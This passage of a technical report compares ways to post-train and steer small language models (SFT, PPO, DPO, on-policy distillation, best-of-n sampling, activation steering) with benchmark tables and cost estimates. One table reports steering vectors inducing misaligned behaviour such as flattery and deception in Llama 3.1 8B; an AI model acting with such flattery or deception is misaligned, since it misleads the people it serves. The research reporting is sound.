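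The methods also hardly differed on anything except the trained task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder problems. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models were within 0.47 points of each other and within 0.3 points of the untrained one. A developer who cares about a narrow task should therefore choose the method by testing on that task, because general benchmarks won't show a difference.

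The study included no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and its SFT and DPO runs used different training data. It shows that SFT is hard to beat for the price when training a small model on a checkable task, but not how the methods compare on human preferences, such as tact.

### PPO and DPO on preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) comes closer to that question. It trained 13-billion-parameter models with each algorithm on exactly the same preference pairs, up to about 61,000 per dataset. PPO did better on average with every dataset. The average differences were:

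| Skill | PPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | +1.3 points |
| Coding | +2.9 points |
| Safety | +2.3 points |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 points |
| AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat ranking | +3.4 points |

The results also depended on the data. On Stack Exchange answers, PPO improved on the SFT model but DPO did not. DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset, while PPO can generate new ones and score them with the reward model, so PPO may depend less on how well the dataset matches the model.

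An advantage of this size can easily disappear. In Malik and colleagues' tests, PPO usually did about as well as DPO when its reward model was suitable, and did much worse when it wasn't. A developer who tries PPO once, with a downloaded reward model, has a fair chance of getting worse results than DPO would give.

Online DPO, which Noukhovitch and colleagues used for their asynchronous runs, needs rollouts and a reward model, as PPO does, but no critic. It makes sense as an alternative to offline DPO when public preference pairs look nothing like the model's own responses.

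### When reinforcement learning adds to SFT

Many developers would run SFT first and then decide whether to continue with RL. A model that still makes many mistakes after SFT will not necessarily improve much with GRPO. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, from August 2026, found this in a comparison that controlled for difficulty on structured generation, in which a model has to produce data in a fixed format.

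This fits with how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. In Noukhovitch's test on competition problems, most of the improvement came from the easiest ones, which the model already solved 22.7% of the time on average. An SFT model that makes many errors may therefore be a good candidate for reinforcement learning, but only if it sometimes gets the same prompts right.

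A model that never succeeds needs to see good responses from somewhere else. More SFT can supply them, and so can a larger model.

### A score for every token

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher". In the simplest form, off-policy distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them with SFT. The student therefore sees only text that the teacher would write. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and it tends to make more mistakes. Thinking Machines also cites evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

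On-policy distillation, the method that restored the company assistant's ability to follow instructions, has the student write the responses instead. The score for token $t$ compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. Training makes tokens with a negative score less probable.

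Suppose a student begins its reply to the panicking user with "Stop", a word to which it assigns a probability of 30% and the teacher assigns 1%. The score for that word is −3.4. The next word is "overthinking", which scores 0 because both models assign it 80%, as an obvious continuation of "Stop". Training therefore corrects the word where the reply went wrong, not the words that followed from it.

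Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student solved it as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the earlier reasoning.

A teacher model scores every token, so a 300-token reply gets 300 scores, where a reward model would give it only one. Each rollout therefore gives the student much more information. The student can also learn from unfinished responses, because a token's score doesn't depend on how the text ends. Developers don't have to train a reward model or buy preference data.

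The change to the software is small. Reinforcement learning programs with a KL penalty already compare the policy's probabilities with a reference model's, so the developer can replace the reference model with the teacher and remove the reward. However, the teacher has to fit in memory or run on a separate server, and it may be much larger than a reward model would have been.

### What distillation costs when the teacher counts

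Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from the same model, which had already been trained on teachers' responses, and both used only maths and code.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
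| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

At $3.28 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning would cost about $59,000 and the distillation about $5,900. Neither figure includes the teacher's own four stages of training. The tenfold saving also comes from a very long run. PocketRL's run on a 7-billion-parameter model took 7.3 GPU-hours, so distillation may save much less at that scale.

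The report also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each set has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one problem.

Thinking Machines counted the teacher model's computation separately. Its runs started from the Qwen3-8B model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024. The table gives the number of operations for each stage, in units of 10²⁰.

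| Stage | Score on AIME 2024 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | About 70% (projected) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

How much distillation saves over more SFT depends on what a developer counts:

- **9 times**, if someone else has already published the teacher's responses for SFT. The student's 15 units then compare with 1.66 for distillation, including the teacher's scoring.
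- **About 18 times** in GPU-hours, on the same assumption. The teacher can score all the tokens of a response in parallel, so this work takes less time than the arithmetic suggests.
- **30 times**, if the developer also has to pay for the teacher to write the responses.

All three figures compare a real run with a projected one. They also leave out the first round of SFT, which both routes need and which took more than seven times as much arithmetic as the distillation. Counting it for both routes reduces the savings in arithmetic from 9 and 30 times to about 3.4 and 4.4 times.

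The last stage is cheap in absolute terms. Its 1.66 × 10²⁰ operations would take about 116 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, and cost roughly $380. The student's slow generation would add to this, but a small company could still afford it.

Thinking Machines also reports a saving of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning, from a different experiment. It trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on maths for 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with shorter responses and smaller batches. But the teacher had to be trained with reinforcement learning first, so the saving only helps a developer who wants to pass on behaviour that another model has already learned.

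### Distillation at smaller sizes

Distillation still does better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, below 8 billion parameters. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student started at 10.0% on AIME 2024. It passed 41% within 150 updates with a variant of on-policy distillation. With GRPO, it reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. However, the 8-billion-parameter teacher had already had 105 steps of GRPO on the task, so the whole project took more training than the student's updates alone.

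Ordinary on-policy distillation was less reliable. A 0.6-billion-parameter student learning logic puzzles improved at first, then collapsed midway through training, and its score was still below its teacher's after it recovered. A student trained with the paper's own variant did not collapse and finished above the teacher's score of 64.5%. A developer should therefore save the student regularly and test it during the run, as with PPO.

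Self-distillation would be cheaper still, because the model teaches itself. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as the solution to a maths problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering, and found that self-distillation made their long reasoning worse. At least for such models, extra information doesn't make up for the lack of a stronger teacher.

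### What released small models use

Some of the best-known developers of small models have settled on distillation. Alibaba used two phases of it for the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first training them on teachers' written responses and then using on-policy distillation with a 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the small versions of a later family that also handles images. DeepSeek trained its small models from 2025 only on written responses. Thinking Machines notes that DeepSeek R1 supplied 800,000 training prompts for versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

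Qwen3's small models learn from human preferences indirectly. The largest models went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards came from rules, some from a language model with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preference data. At 32 billion parameters, this stage raised the score on Arena Hard, the automatic chat benchmark, from 88.5 to 92.8 when the model answered without long reasoning. The small models benefited by imitating the large ones, so Alibaba paid for the preference data and the reward model once and spread the cost over the whole family.

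The finished models show how much of the teacher's behaviour reached each size. All these scores are for answers without long reasoning.

| Model | Following instructions (IF-eval) | Chat (Arena Hard) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one of the teachers | 83.2 | 92.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 86.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 79.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 66.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
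| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 6.5 | 28.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter student follows simple, checkable instructions almost as well as the teacher. Chat and writing scores fall steadily as the models get smaller, and the smallest model's chat score is very low. Alibaba did not publish versions of these small models trained with RLHF instead, so we can't tell from the table whether human feedback would have helped them more. The scores do suggest that models below about 2 billion parameters fall well short in open-ended conversation, even with a very good teacher.

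Some developers train small models without relying on a teacher's scores. The recipe for Tülu 3, which includes an 8-billion-parameter version, uses SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Distillation, meanwhile, is no longer just a cheap substitute for small models. Lambert describes on-policy distillation in very large models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers train several specialist teachers and then distil them all into one model.

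### What a teacher cannot supply

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text. Any open-weight model can provide this, but a commercial service may return only finished responses. The two models' probabilities can also be compared directly only if both models split text into the same tokens, so the teacher usually comes from the same family as the student.

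Even if a developer can download or query a model, the provider's terms or the model's licence may forbid training another model on its outputs, just as OpenAI's terms can restrict the use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. A company that plans to sell its product should check this before generating any data, since replacing the teacher later means repeating the training.

The deeper limitation of distillation is that it rewards the student for writing exactly as the teacher would, even if the teacher is long-winded. If a company's customers prefer two blunt sentences to a sympathetic paragraph, more distillation won't teach the student that.

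A developer who can describe the preference can often get around this by putting the description in the teacher's prompt. For example, the teacher can score the student's responses with a style guide in its prompt, and the student learns to follow the guide without seeing it. This is a form of self-distillation if the teacher and student are the same model, but a tone of voice is easier to teach than a solution to a hard problem.

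Some preferences are hard to put into words. If no available teacher model writes in the preferred way, even when prompted to, the developer has to collect comparisons. DPO is the cheapest way to use them, and a reward model is worth building only if training on fresh responses from the model gives better results than DPO.

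## Can a small model be steered without retraining it?

Within limits, a developer can change a small model's behaviour without retraining it by adding instructions to the prompt, by generating several responses and keeping the best (best-of-n sampling), or by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations (activation steering). On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, activation steering produces broad traits such as enthusiasm about as well as a plain instruction does, but it mostly fails when the model has to use a particular word. Nobody appears to have compared steering with full RLHF on the same small model.

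| Method | Preparation | Extra cost of every call |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writing and testing an instruction | The instruction's tokens |
| Best-of-n sampling | Preference pairs and a reward model | n − 1 more responses, and n scores |
| Activation steering | Running a few hundred short prompts once | Almost nothing |
| RLHF | Preference pairs, a reward model and a training run | Nothing |

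### Prompting

An instruction at the start of a prompt affects the whole reply because every later token can attend to it. At Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B, a 200-token style guide adds only $40 per million calls. If the instruction never changes, the GPU can process it once and keep the result in the attention cache. The cached style guide takes up 23 MB for a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B.

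The drawback is that the smallest models follow instructions much less reliably, as the Qwen3 family's IF-eval scores show.

Adding examples to the prompt can help steer a small model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models showed particular traits, first with an instruction alone and then with three preference pairs added as examples. With the examples, the average score rose from 2.90 to 3.35 out of 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.90 to 3.24 for Qwen2.5-7B, but hardly changed for Gemma 2 9B. If each pair is 500 tokens long, the three pairs add $300 per million calls. Using up to 16 pairs often improved scores little further, and sometimes made the model worse at using an exact word or phrase.

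### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model only to choose among the small model's responses. The small model's weights stay the same, so the developer can replace the reward model or switch the method off at any time.

If a model gives the panicking user the warm reply 20% of the time and a reward model prefers that reply, the user gets it unless every sampled response is blunt. The chance of a warm reply is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four responses and 97% with 16.

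There is a limit to how far this can move a model. Imagine ranking everything the model might write to a prompt on a scale $u$ from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One response is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ lands at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses all have to rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the same upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model as for rejection sampling, which appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024):

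$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | Upper bound | Actual divergence with the two replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.44 |

The actual figures are lower because only two replies are possible, so the samples often repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate for such cases.

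Moving further from the original model quickly becomes impractical. By the same formula, a divergence of 5 would take at least 400 responses per call, and a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000. A model trained with reinforcement learning can diverge that far while generating only one response per call. A small n also leaves less room for overoptimisation, but sampling with a large n will still produce responses that the reward model overrates.

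Best-of-n can work well on small models if the reward model is good, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' tests on Llama 7B.

### When a training run becomes cheaper

Best-of-n and RLHF need the same preference pairs and the same reward model, so the choice between them depends partly on how many calls the product will serve. If a training run costs $C$, generating one more response costs $g$ and scoring a response costs $s$, training becomes cheaper after

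$$N = \frac{C}{(n-1)\,g + n\,s} \text{ calls.}$$

For 200-token prompts and 300-token responses, $g$ is about $0.00022 at Tinker's prices for Qwen3-8B. A reward model of the same size would read 500 tokens per response, so $s$ is about $0.0001. Each call then costs an extra $0.00106 with four responses and $0.0049 with 16.

| Cost of training | Calls before training is cheaper than best-of-4 | Calls before training is cheaper than best-of-16 |
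|---|---|---|
| $49, one chat run on Tinker with a reward model and a reference model | 46,000 | 10,000 |
| $440, one run at the price of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 415,000 | 90,000 |
| $8,800, a project with 20 such runs | 8.3 million | 1.8 million |

The calculation assumes that the trained model is as good as the best-of-n responses. It also leaves out engineering time, which would favour best-of-n. A prototype with a few hundred users may never reach even 46,000 calls, while a popular service could pass 8 million in a week.

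A developer with spare GPU capacity would pay less than these prices suggest, because a GPU can generate a small batch of responses in little more time than it takes to generate one.

Generating several replies on a phone and scoring them takes more time and battery than generating one. Qwen3-0.6B generates about 80 tokens per second on mobile hardware, so four 300-token replies would take 15 seconds if the phone generated them one after another. The app can't display the reply as it is generated, because the reward model has to score all the finished versions first.

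### Building a steering vector

Activation steering avoids most of these running costs. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds to its values. In Gemma 2 2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so moving the numbers in that direction strengthens the trait.

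Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the standard recipe to build vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For a warm tone, it would go like this:

1. **Write contrasting prompts.** Five instructions ask for warm replies and five ask for blunt ones. The developer combines each with the same 20 questions, which gives 200 prompts.
2. **Record activations.** The model processes all the prompts, and the program saves the residual stream at one layer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 of 32.
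3. **Average each group.** This gives one mean list for "warm" and one for "blunt". The content of the questions largely cancels out because both groups have the same questions.
4. **Subtract.** The warm mean minus the blunt mean is the steering vector.
5. **Add it at run time.** While the model writes, the program adds the vector to the same layer at each token, multiplied by a strength coefficient.

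In symbols,

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{warm}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{blunt}}), \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer and $\lambda$ is the strength. With only three numbers per token, the warm mean might be (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and the blunt mean (0.1, 0.3, −0.4), so the vector is (0.8, −0.1, 0). At a strength of 2, it changes an activation of (0.3, 0.5, 1.0) to (1.9, 0.3, 1.0).

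Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, report that their whole automated procedure takes about 100 seconds, which would cost nine cents on an H100. A vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up less than 10 kB, compared with about 50 MB for a typical LoRA adapter, so an app could store hundreds of vectors and switch between them. However, the developer needs the model's weights and software that can change its activations, so the method doesn't work through an ordinary commercial API.

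### Choosing the strength

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the trait. Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. The trait typically became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then faded. The coherence of the answers and their relevance to the question kept falling as the coefficient rose.

The peak arises because the later layers of the model learned to process a certain range of activations. Weak steering stays within that range and makes the answer show more of the trait, but strong steering produces activations unlike any from training, and the output becomes gibberish that doesn't show the trait.

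This may happen at lower steering strengths in small models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked at strengths up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper concludes that larger models withstand steering better, but one of its results contradicts this. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 55 or more examples, the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, while the larger model's fell by 7–8%.

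Steering for less time can limit the damage. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or for a short span starting there, and then let the model write normally. The altered activations remain in the attention cache, so they can still influence later tokens, much as an instruction would. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general ability. The trade-off between steering effect and general ability was competitive with prompting. A developer can try this with an existing vector.

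### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The best-known comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. The table averages the results from two layers of each model.

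| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| SFT, all weights | 0.68 | – |
| SFT with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The simple vector from the five-step recipe scored about a third as high as prompting on the smaller model. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, scored even lower. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought such features close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to choose them.

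The concepts in AxBench are often narrow, and Xu and colleagues showed that narrowness greatly affects the results. They tested three versions of each goal. The broadest might be to sound enthusiastic, the next to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray". The table shows scores out of 4, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact word or phrase |
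|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Vector trained on preference pairs (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Both kinds of vector steered broad traits about as well as a plain instruction, though an instruction with examples did better. The simple vector was hardly better than no steering at getting the model to use exact words. Adding the same vector at every token can make a model sound more enthusiastic, but it can't place "hooray" at one suitable point in the reply.

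Bas and Novak found a similar divide between dispositions and knowledge. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how strongly Llama 3.1 8B showed each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates or vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

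To imitate Marie Curie, the model has to recall facts about her, and a vector is a poor way to supply facts. The personality scores look good, but they measure only the trait. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 for prompting. If those averages include the highest steering coefficients, a well-chosen coefficient would reduce relevance and coherence less.

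Cui and Chen's results fit this pattern. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 18 multiple-choice tasks. They built vectors from each model's mistakes by subtracting the activations for its wrong answers from those for the right ones. The best versions raised accuracy by 10.1% on social bias, 5.2% on moral judgement and 34.8% on truthfulness and resistance to flattery. They did not consistently improve accuracy on science questions or law-school admission problems, which depend on knowledge and reasoning.

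On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, steering raised accuracy by 22%, compared with 9% for SFT. The vectors for truthfulness and flattery produced the largest gains, but they also caused the largest drops on MMLU, which were substantial. Steering alone was not consistently better than putting ten examples in the prompt, but adding it to those examples improved the results further.

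### Models that follow prompts poorly

Much of prompting's lead depends on the model following instructions well. In AxBench, its advantage over LoRA shrank from 0.48 points at 9 billion parameters to 0.07 at 2 billion. The simple steering vector was still far behind at the smaller size, so weak prompt-following alone isn't a reason to use one.

Better vectors can reverse the ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction changes a model's activations and found that it pushes hard on some tokens and barely affects others. They trained steering modules to imitate this. At each layer, the module calculates the strength for each token from the token's own activations:

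$$h' = h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\; v$$

Here $w$, $b$ and $v$ are trained, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. On AxBench's layer-20 tests, the best version scored higher than prompting with both Gemma 2 2B (0.87 compared with 0.73) and the 9-billion-parameter model (1.12 compared with 1.08). Part of the gain with the 2B model came with a loss of relevance to the question.

They also tested formatting instructions from IF-eval. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model followed.

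| Model | Prompt | Best steering method | Best combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Steering beat prompting on the two models that followed prompts worst, and did worse on the other two. Its 1.9-point lead on Gemma 2 2B may mean little, because the comparison uses the best of six steering methods, chosen after seeing the scores, which inflates steering's result. Combining steering with prompting had a much clearer benefit, about 20 points on Gemma 2 2B and 24 on Mistral 7B, though the answers were usually a little less coherent.

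Simple vectors remained weak on small models. Heyman and Vandeputte tested one on Llama 3.2 3B, setting its strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The simple vector scored 28.9 for showing the intended personality, compared with 91.5 for a prompt. Steering all layers with trained vectors scored up to 95.8.

There is little evidence on steering models below 2 billion parameters. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested simple vectors on Pythia models and could steer 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion. The task was to change the next word of a factual sentence, so the result may not apply to tone, but it gives little reason to expect steering to help a model too small to follow prompts.

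### Why a vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A steering vector can move a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average while moving it the wrong way on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 behaviours on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, measuring the effect on each question separately. For several behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. For example, if 55% of inputs move two points in the right direction and 45% move one point in the wrong direction, the average is still a gain of 0.65 points.

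Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour. The questions were multiple-choice, and the vectors often worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A" rather than "B", or the other way round, even though the data used to build them was balanced. When Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's message, the vectors usually still worked, but less well, and a few stopped working.

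Hao and colleagues found a sharper failure when they built vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on 540 realistic requests. The vectors made no clear difference to the model's behaviour. The requests differed from the questions in format as well as content, so the test doesn't show that every vector fails on new topics, but it does suggest building the vector from prompts like those the product will receive. About 80 to 100 examples were enough, and more added little.

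Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict reliability from the activations themselves, using Llama 2 7B and 36 behaviours. Two measures worked:

- **Agreement:** each pair of contrasting examples gives its own difference in activations. Steering is more reliable when these differences point in similar directions.
- **Separation:** the program measures how far each example lies along the vector. Steering is more reliable when the positive and negative examples form two distinct groups.

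Bas and Novak, by contrast, found that the gap between positive and negative examples predicted nothing, with a correlation of −0.05. The two results may be compatible, because a gap is informative only relative to the spread within each group. A gap of 2 separates the groups clearly if the spread is 0.5, but not if it is 4.

Billa offers a test, which needs no training, of whether steering towards a particular word is likely to work. It applies the model's output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer and measures how often the correct word already ranks first. Across 24 concepts and five models, the highest score from any layer correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91. The test also helps to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, steering at the recommended layer changed the answer from London to Paris, while steering at the middle layer, the usual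 choice, had no effect.

These checks take minutes, but they don't replace a test on real prompts. The developer should count how many answers changed in each direction, as with compression.

### Training the vector itself

Instead of computing the vectors from averages, a developer can freeze the model and train them with reinforcement learning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, using one vector per layer and a verifiable reward. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on the same set of problems.

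| Model | Before | All weights | LoRA | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain from training all the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, they contain about 131,000 parameters, as many as a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a single weight matrix. But the starting scores were near zero, which makes the vectors' effect look larger than it was. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 68.5% on the same benchmark under other conditions, so much of its gain probably came from learning the format.

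Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, used distillation. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and a verifiable reward, then trained steering vectors to make the frozen original model match the teacher. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science, code and instruction following. On most tasks, one vector for each steered layer recovered over 85% of the gain from full training.

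The vectors worked much less well when the teacher was not the same model trained with reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. Reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, so a constant shift can reproduce most of the change, but a very different teacher requires corrections that vary with the input. Fixed vectors also did poorly in the layers nearest the output. Letting their strength vary from token to token, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's method, improved the results.

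Both approaches still require the model to write every rollout in full, which can take more than half the time of a reinforcement learning run. Sinii and colleagues describe their method as needing drastically less computing, but training still has to work backwards through the frozen layers to find out how each vector should change. The saving is in optimiser memory, and LoRA already provides most of it. Cai and colleagues' method needs more computing than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it takes a finished run to produce the teacher and then a distillation run. Its practical benefit is a very small file that the developer can switch on and off.

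Steering vectors can also help during ordinary training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts when every answer is wrong. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adjusts the advantages of these wrong answers using the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and the resulting gains carried over to new maths problems. This makes better use of rollouts the developer has already paid for.

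All these experiments used verifiable rewards. To fit a model to human preferences instead, a developer can train a vector on preference pairs with a loss similar to DPO's, as RePS and *YaPO* (2026) do. This method needs no rollouts or reward model, but its results don't show what full RLHF would have achieved with the same pairs.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

The nearest substitute is a test on Gemma 2 2B in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025). It compared training all the weights with training a small adapter that strengthens or weakens sparse autoencoder features at one layer, depending on the input. Both versions used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, on the UltraFeedback preference pairs.

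| Gemma 2 2B | Preference loss (lower is better) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| Steering adapter | 2.58 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 7.1 |
| All weights | 2.19 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 4.4 |

The adapter achieved 92% of the reduction in loss, but fixed vectors did much worse. Freezing the weights did not protect the model's other abilities, since both versions lost nearly all their skill at grade-school maths.

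Ferrao and colleagues also used the features to examine what the adapter had learned. When they switched off its changes to style and formatting features, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its changes to honesty, safety and ethics features raised the loss to only 2.63. Most of the apparent gain in meeting human preferences therefore came from presentation, which a developer could probably have requested in a prompt.

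SimPO uses neither a reward model nor rollouts, and a lower loss doesn't prove that people would prefer the answers. A direct test would train a steering vector and a full RLHF policy from the same SFT model and preference pairs, then have people compare the two models' replies with those from a good prompt.
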